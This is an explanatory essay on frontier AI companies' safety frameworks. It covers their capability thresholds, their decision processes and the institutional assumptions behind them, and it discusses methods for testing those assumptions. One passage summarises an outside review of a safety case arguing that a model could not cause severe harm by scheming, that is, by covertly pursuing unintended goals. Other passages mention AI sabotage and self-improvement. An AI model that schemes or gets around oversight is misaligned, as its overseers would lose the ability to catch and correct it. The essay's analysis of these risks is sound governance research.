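# The institutional assumptions behind frontier AI safety frameworks, and how to test them

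## What do frontier safety frameworks promise, and what do they take for granted?

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and what it does about the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits "severe" to events that kill or badly injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most frameworks cover a short list of dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research itself. Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, but a California law now requires the largest developers to publish one and comply with it.

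Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment, a promise to put a stated safeguard in place, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. Part of the appeal is that a company can make such a promise early, because people who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous may still agree on what should happen if they do.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to publish their own policies, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published policies by the time METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment and some form of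 accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions under which the company would halt development.

### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks shows how such a commitment works, because the company went through every step of it in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI begins by naming a threat, which it tracks closely only if it can describe a plausible way for the model to cause severe harm, measure the relevant ability, and show that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. In the case of cyberattacks, a model that could find and exploit software flaws everywhere might let a single attacker break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

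The framework then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each danger, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Whether a model meets these descriptions depends a good deal on how one reads "many" or "well-defended". One part of OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is more exact. A model is Critical if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up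 for several months.

The company then tests the model. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the best supporting tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. It also weighs other evidence before deciding, and may order slower studies such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

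The company's obligations at that point depend on the level. At High, it must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

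On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, with strengthened protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

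This is evidence that an if-then commitment can change what a company does, since OpenAI interrupted valuable work just because it could not rule out a danger. It is much weaker evidence about whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had promised to bring in government agencies and some safety organisations to test what the model could do, but under the framework OpenAI's own leadership decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

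### The frameworks in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to create new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that sabotage by the systems becomes plausible. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

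Anthropic sets out two lists for each threshold, covering what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists can differ a good deal. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to draw up policy advice for governments. It thinks the industry should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse the model or steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would probably take security near the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, in Anthropic's view. It expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee it. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to keep its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, so it no longer promises to follow the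 industry list on its own.

Much of the "then" in Anthropic's if-then commitments is now a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing that the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is sound. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

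OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older. Version 2 dates from April 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 the company added a companion document for its legal duties in California and Europe, while calling the framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). It has been revising the framework since August, when it announced that it needed something broader (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026; Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI was still working on a text to codify its newer practices when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. It gave an overview of those practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, but does not seem to have published a replacement for version 2.

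Google DeepMind's framework has gone through four versions in under two years, according to the dates in the company's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is 3.1, dated 17 April. Its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the new version adds a lower tier for significant but less than severe risks. The company also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually means safeguards. But if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of adjusting the alert.

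Before it releases a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The decision falls to "the appropriate governance function", but the framework does not identify who that is. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement but its governance section as thin, with most of the judgement left inside the company. That seems fair, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks do identify who decides.

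METR's comparison has shorter entries for two other large developers, Meta and xAI, and quotes their policies as of December 2025. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk level if it cannot mitigate the danger. xAI says only that it "may utilize" numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control, which is much weaker than a promise.

| Company and version | Main thresholds | Promised response | Who decides |
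|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Known weapons; new weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Company safeguards for each threshold; regular Risk Reports weighing risk against benefit | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if marginal risk is central |
| OpenAI, 2 | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
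| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research; lower tracked levels for some risks | Response plan after an alert; safety case before release at a critical level | An unnamed "governance function" |

### What makes an assumption institutional

An institutional assumption is something a framework needs to be true of companies, governments, markets, auditors or the pace of the field, whether or not the text mentions it. A technical assumption, by contrast, is about how a technology behaves. Anthropic, for instance, guards against weapons misuse with classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Whether the classifiers block a certain kind of request is a technical question, and testers could make progress on it by attacking them for a month. But Anthropic also exempts some trusted users, so the protection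 depends on employees granting exemptions carefully, even when a large customer is in a hurry. Work on the classifiers can't establish that employees do this.

Frameworks also contain value judgements, which people can criticise but not test. For example, OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of casualties, and no observation could show that it should have chosen hundreds.

Clauses in actual frameworks often mix value judgements with factual assumptions. Google DeepMind considers a release more acceptable if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. This requires a value judgement about how much added risk is tolerable. It also depends on what other companies' models can do and how well they are safeguarded, which Google DeepMind could get wrong.

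Some of the frameworks' assumptions are explicit, and others are implied. Google DeepMind writes that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the commitment doesn't include the conditions that would make a halt possible. OpenAI would have to notice the model's ability during training. Its leaders would have to accept a recommendation they are free to reject, and its investors and customers would have to tolerate a delay of unknown length. If a competitor reached the same level and carried on, the halt would protect the public less than it appears to. OpenAI also writes the standard for lifting the halt, so somebody outside the company would need to be able to tell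 whether that standard is demanding or just convenient for OpenAI.

Put the same question to the other clauses, and seven assumptions come up again and again:

- Capabilities grow slowly enough for a company to test one model and prepare its safeguards before a much stronger one arrives.
- Tests register that a model has crossed a threshold. This is partly a technical matter, but it also depends on whether the company gives its testers enough time and access.
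- Competitors hold back too, or at least a company can find out whether they do.
- Governments act where a single company cannot. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers.
- Markets tolerate delay, so that a company which stops can still pay for its computers and keep its customers.
- The company follows its own rules when they become expensive, and does not rewrite them first.
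- Outsiders can check what the company reports. Anthropic plans for external reviewers but concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such work.

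## How can a hidden assumption be found and tested?

Companies rarely list the assumptions behind their frameworks, so anyone who wants to test them has to find them first. The US Army had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it was trying to plan thirty years ahead, largely by extending current trends. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), dates an alternative to 1987, when he and his RAND colleague Morlie Levin began working on the problem. Their approach started from the assumptions in the Army's existing plans.

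### Assumption-based planning

The method has five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each of these, they choose indicators (Dewar calls them signposts), which are observable signs that the assumption is holding or failing. They then plan shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, someone has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour to lend another car in case the first one still breaks down is a hedging action.

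A load-bearing assumption is one that must be true for a commitment to work. In the RAND report *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) suggest negating each assumption to see how much of the plan would have to change. One Army plan assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations, but the plan would have stayed the same if the Army had fought alone. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it was in serious trouble if they were not.

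An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Planners have to choose this period first, because any assumption could fail over a long enough time. The Army used 25 to 30 years. One or two years seems more sensible for safety frameworks, given how often companies replace them.

Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for statements that reflect a choice. An army that plans to stress offensive operations has decided against something else, and one can ask what it must believe about the world for this to be the right decision. A plan to produce excellent soldiers reveals much less, since no army would plan the opposite. Similarly, a company's promise to stop training under certain conditions is worth examining for assumptions, but its promise to take safety seriously probably isn't. Missing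 contingency plans are another clue. If a plan relies on a weapon but doesn't cover what to do if it fails, the planners probably assumed that it would work.

Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army plan, eight of them unstated. To find out which were vulnerable, they asked sixteen experts to imagine waking after thirty years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world to work out what the Army's job now was. If an expert asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman, the Army's planners probably needed to consider a change in that role. This exercise would transfer easily to safety frameworks. Someone who had slept through two years of AI development might ask whether a rival had released a dangerous model without safeguards, or whether any company had paid a fine.

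Good indicators are clear and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues borrow an example from the oil company Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and high prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35 percent of the market. Shell's planners reasoned that the limit would not survive a political thaw, so they listed reformers whose rise would signal one, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Other assumptions have no clear indicator. When the Army's planners considered a world in which the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping from the United States, they could not find any single event that would show whether this had happened.

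There is little hard evidence that the method works. Dewar concedes that it is difficult to measure how many surprises it has prevented, and offers anecdotes instead. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer that its plans assumed an endless boom, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the point. The method is a disciplined way of asking questions, and its results depend on the people using it.

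### Safety cases and defeaters

Safety engineers make assumptions visible by writing out the whole argument that a system is safe, which is called a safety case. Google DeepMind already requires safety cases before some releases, and OpenAI has discussed using them for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace companies and carmakers also use it.

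In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and evidence at the bottom. Suppose a company claims that a model is below its cyberattack threshold because the model failed three tests of hacking skill. This follows only if no fourth skill would be enough to cross the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby call this extra condition a side claim, or assumption, and want the company to support it with evidence like any other claim. If the company has no evidence yet, it can mark the gap with a placeholder.

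A defeater is a fact that would undo a claim. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as when an outside researcher gets the supposedly harmless model to break into a well-defended network. Others only remove the reason to believe it. If the company tested last month's version of the model, the new version may still be below the threshold, but the tests don't show that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for defeaters systematically, because people who build a case for their own product tend to notice whatever supports it.

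*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. The argument relied on the premise that a scheming model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people from doing so. This premise is an institutional assumption, and the reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting it.

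The reviewers also found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about whether oversight would stop deliberate sabotage, but they show that ordinary controls sometimes let through a single disastrous change.

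The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They recommended that the safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, which amounts to asking for an indicator.

One danger of writing everything out is what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They think AI developers could fall into this because developers tend to write the case after building the model, whereas engineers in other industries start at the design stage.

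Putting numbers on confidence is also tricky. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small piece of a cybersecurity argument with seven independent components. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, if a framework rested on seven independent assumptions and each was 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them held would be about 48%. The 90% is invented, and real assumptions are not independent. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends keeping a written record for each defeater, including why reviewers raised or dismissed it, what they were assuming, and how much it could weaken the argument.

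### Five ways a commitment can fail

After negating an assumption, the auditor works out what would happen to the commitment. There are five main possibilities.

| Failure | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | The dangerous condition arises, but the framework's tests do not register it in time | A company tests a model in March, gives it better tools in April, and learns in June that it can now run cyberattacks |
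| Impossible duty | The company notices the trigger but cannot carry out the promised safeguard | A company promises security against foreign spies, but no data centre it can rent offers this |
| Waiver | A clause in the framework itself lets the duty lapse | A company skips a safeguard because its framework allows this once a rival has released a similar model |
| Rewriting | The company changes the commitment before or just as it would bind | Two weeks before a launch, a company raises the threshold its new model was about to cross |
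| Unpunished breach | The company breaks the commitment and nothing follows | A company publishes a promised safety report four months late, and no regulator, customer or director reacts |

These failures need different remedies. Better tests would help with a missed trigger but not with a waiver, where the company has technically kept its word. One failure can also lead to another, since a company that discovers it has an impossible duty has an obvious motive to rewrite it.

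Rewriting is the hardest to judge, since companies also revise their frameworks for good reasons. A useful check is to apply the old and new texts to the model the company is about to release. If the new text requires less for that model, the company should give a specific reason for the change, not just say that it has learned more.

### Working through one clause

A developer might promise, "we will delay deployment until safeguards are adequate". OpenAI says, in a passage METR quotes in its comparison, that it does not deploy models at the High level until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". For such a promise to work, someone has to notice that the model may be dangerous, measure the danger, decide whether the safeguards are adequate, pay for the delay, and enforce the promise if the company breaks it. An auditor can write down who is responsible for each step and then consider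 what would happen if they didn't do it.

The company's testers are responsible for noticing when a model reaches a trigger. Suppose the product team improves the model after the final test and doesn't tell them. The company then releases a version it has not really tested and misses a trigger. Two good indicators are whether the version on sale matches the one in the test report, and how many days separate the last test from the release. Outsiders can often check these dates, and a company would struggle to fake them for long.

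The testers also have to measure both the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards. If they underestimate the abilities or overestimate the safeguards, the result is again a missed trigger, even though everyone at the company may sincerely believe it has kept its promise. If they realise that no available test can show whether the safeguards are adequate, the company has an impossible duty. One indicator is how long the safeguards last once the public has access to the model.

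The company's leaders usually make the decision. Suppose they have already announced a launch date and call the safeguards adequate to meet it. If the framework doesn't define "adequate", they haven't broken any rule, and the vague word has served as a waiver. If the framework does define it and they loosen the definition, they have rewritten the framework. An auditor could track how often leaders overrule their safety staff and check whether the company wrote down its standard before it saw the test results.

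A company that delays a model until its safeguards are ready must itself cover the lost sales and the continuing cost of staff and computers. If it can survive a two-month delay but the safeguards take six months, it cannot meet its duty to wait. Indicators of whether it can afford to wait include how long its cash would last without revenue from the new model and whether it has promised customers a release date.

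Enforcement needs someone outside the chain of command who learns of a breach and has the power to respond, such as a regulator, a court or an independent board. The best indicator of whether they would respond is what happened after the last breach. If nobody can name a previous breach, there may have been none, or nobody may have been in a position to see them.

All five assumptions are load-bearing, since a dangerous model could reach the public if any of them failed. Which ones are vulnerable depends on the company. A company with plenty of cash and a rushed testing team should worry first about the assumption on noticing. It could program its release system to reject any version without a matching test report, as a shaping action, and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly after release, as a hedging action. For a company short of money, a sensible shaping action would be to avoid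 contracts with fixed launch dates, and a hedging action could be to prepare a limited release to vetted customers.

The five questions still rest on the assumption that the danger begins with deployment. But a model might cause harm while only employees are using it, or a thief might steal it before launch. Either would defeat the claim that delaying deployment keeps the public safe, even if the company kept its promise to delay. So it makes sense to search for defeaters as well as go through a fixed list of roles.

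### What the existing ratings test

Several organisations already review safety frameworks, mostly by examining the documents. METR's comparison records which of nine common elements each company's policy contains, which is useful for finding omissions. But METR counts xAI's loosely worded thresholds alongside other companies' firm promises, so the two can look the same in the tally. Readers can still judge the difference from the passages METR quotes.

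*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024), written when only four companies had published frameworks, proposed grading them from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators. The rubric comes closer to testing assumptions, because graders should ask whether the steps from the framework's rules to lower risk rest on "reasonable assumptions", and whether the company has invited outsiders to challenge the key ones. Alaga and colleagues also suggest audits with access to confidential information and important staff, which could examine much more than the framework's text. They acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that the rubric gives them all equal weight. An auditor using Dewar's method would not weight them equally, because a single failed assumption can make a framework fail even if it is excellent in every other respect.

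SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18% in 2025. It rated none of them better than "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google DeepMind had scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. It is reasonable for a rating like this to give credit for solid commitments, but they can still depend on a false assumption.

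The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July, is the broadest of these reviews. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey that five of the nine answered. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
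|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute sometimes looks beyond the text, for instance by assessing the tests that companies actually ran and their record with whistleblowers. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors did. These are examples of the rewriting and waivers described above.

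The grades for the frameworks themselves are less informative about assumptions. They cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and none of these four headings covers whether rivals will hold back or whether the company could afford to stop. Each expert also chose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute published only the averages. So readers can learn that OpenAI's framework earned a C+, but not which assumption would have to fail for the framework to stop working. The grades are also slightly out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before OpenAI restricted its work on Astra.

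### The charge of unjustified confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a more fundamental criticism. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. They examined five frameworks in force around March 2025.

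Collman and colleagues argue that a company lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for those, and then treats whatever it has not found as safe. None of the five frameworks estimates the chance that the company failed to think of a danger, failed to detect it, or could not contain it. Collman and colleagues illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that pose severe risks, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The added words reveal an unstated assumption that the company's assessment is correct.

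They contrast this with older industries. Oil companies, they say, investigate accidents partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones, and NASA often publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They want AI companies to publish similar numbers, even if these are guesses, so that others can criticise them. They suspect that companies avoid this because an honest estimate would frighten investors and politicians.

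Collman and colleagues make explicit what the frameworks assume about the companies' knowledge, which few of the ratings do. Their argument doesn't depend on their view that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. Someone who thought the risk was 1% could still want to know how a company had arrived at its figure. Their demand for numbers is more debatable. Barrett and colleagues found it very hard to produce credible ones even for a small part of a safety case, and a made-up probability could reassure people more than an honest "we don't know". But if a company cannot give even a rough range, that is important for readers to know.

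Some of the criticism is out of date, since OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound and Anthropic's Risk Reports are at least the kind of accounting that Collman and colleagues found missing. Another complaint still matters for the worked clause. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, but it dropped that promise in a later version. In Dewar's terms, the company removed a shaping action and kept the duty that relied on it.

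### Where the method runs out

Auditors have blind spots too. Dewar says that planners cannot identify every way a plan could fail. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. This should help, but outsiders often resemble one another. For example, all the participants in the Army's sleeping exercise worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers. An outside evaluator embedded in a company may see more than someone who only reads its publications, but could also come to share the company's outlook.

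Some assumptions stay hidden because questioning them would be awkward. The Army's planners took for granted that a separate Army would still exist in fifteen years. An AI company may similarly take for granted that it should keep building frontier models. Collman and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, Anthropic had not published a quantified case that its work reduces risk overall.

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to involve the organisation's leaders before shortening a long list of assumptions. That makes sense for an army, but one of the assumptions behind a safety framework is that the company's leaders will follow their own rules, so those leaders should not decide whether to remove it from the list.

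Other assumptions can be tested only by real events. No interview or document can establish whether a board would give up a year's revenue to keep a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of restricting work on it, so that episode is hardly any evidence about a year-long delay. A company could rehearse a longer halt, but everyone involved would know that no revenue was at risk.

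In such cases the first clear sign may be the failure itself. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which came as a surprise on the battlefield, and conclude that planners facing this sort of risk should hedge immediately instead of waiting for a warning. A company unsure whether its own board would stop a launch might hedge now by giving an outside body the power to stop one.

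## Will capabilities grow slowly enough for the tests to keep up?

A test result describes a model on the day of the test, but the company usually keeps improving the model afterwards. Frameworks account for this with repeated tests, a margin between what the tested model can do and the capability threshold, and promises of regular reports. These measures work only if no very dangerous capability appears between tests.

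Anthropic has changed all three, and gives some of the reasons in its changelog. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a full assessment every three months. In October 2024 it moved to an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model that had finished its main training. Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule kept its teams running tests when they could have been designing better ones. A good test twice a year may well be more useful than a poor one every quarter.

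Effective compute measures progress as if it all came from extra computing power. If a company trains with three times as much computing power as last year, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, its effective compute has grown ninefold. Anthropic uses these figures as an example of a normal year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow ninefold every six months, or 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase would take less than four months. So a rule based on effective compute, unlike one based on the calendar, brings the tests forward when progress speeds up.

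The 2023 policy also had a sixfold margin, meaning roughly that a model had to be far enough below the threshold that reaching it would take six times as much effective compute. Because models were to be tested at every fourfold increase, the next test would come before the margin ran out, which left some room for error. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise one. It instead asked its staff to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the model's abilities. The new standard is honest about the uncertainty, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a sixfold margin, which could be checked at least in principle.

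Since February 2026, the main interval has again been set by the calendar, with three to six months between Risk Reports. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises an update between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It promises another within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those models. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be some time after the model gained the ability that raised the risk.

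The other frameworks rely on gradual progress in less obvious ways. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds help only if a model sets off the alert well before it reaches the critical level, and OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models help only if the company notices the danger during training.

### How far can a model get in six months?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model might finish a two-hour task in minutes. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that public models reached horizons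 of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

To find the growth between two tests, divide the gap by the doubling time and raise two to that power.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Growth in six months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Growth in a year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Time before a threefold margin runs out | 11 months | 5.7 months |

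Capabilities now grow about as much in three months as they did in six under the old trend. Suppose a company decided in early 2025 to test every six months and to require a threefold margin in task length. At the old rate, it could expect about five months after the second test to prepare safeguards before the margin ran out. At the new rate, the margin runs out about a week before the second test, so the company would have a model over the threshold without knowing it, even though it had followed its rule exactly.

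However, no framework defines danger in hours of work, and task length is only a stand-in for it. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that a computer can grade. These tasks are fairly close to what OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold describes, but much further from making a biological weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. The 50% success rate is also somewhat arbitrary, since a hacker who can try a hundred times may need only one success, while someone with a single attempt needs a far more reliable model.

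Models also improve unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and when the models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. A company that used the 3.6-month figure for every kind of danger would probably test too often for some and might not test often enough for cyberattacks.

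### METR's look inside Anthropic

Time horizons describe public models, which may be months behind a company's internal ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available evidence on progress inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

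METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, the models now improve about as much in a six-month gap between reports as they used to in a year.

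The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 the old schedules would be adequate. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

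METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and it guesses that AI's own help with research accounts for about 80% of it. This matters when choosing a testing interval, because AI that speeds up research could shorten the doubling time again. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the finding rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any speedup from AI, but that the shortage could still limit the speedup later.

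The public can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is hinting that the private case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so even someone who could read it might not be able to settle the matter.

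The same project shows how quickly a report can go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses what Anthropic wrote in August about its models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, and at the current rate task length doubles in about 110 days.

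### Google's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different account in an interview. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

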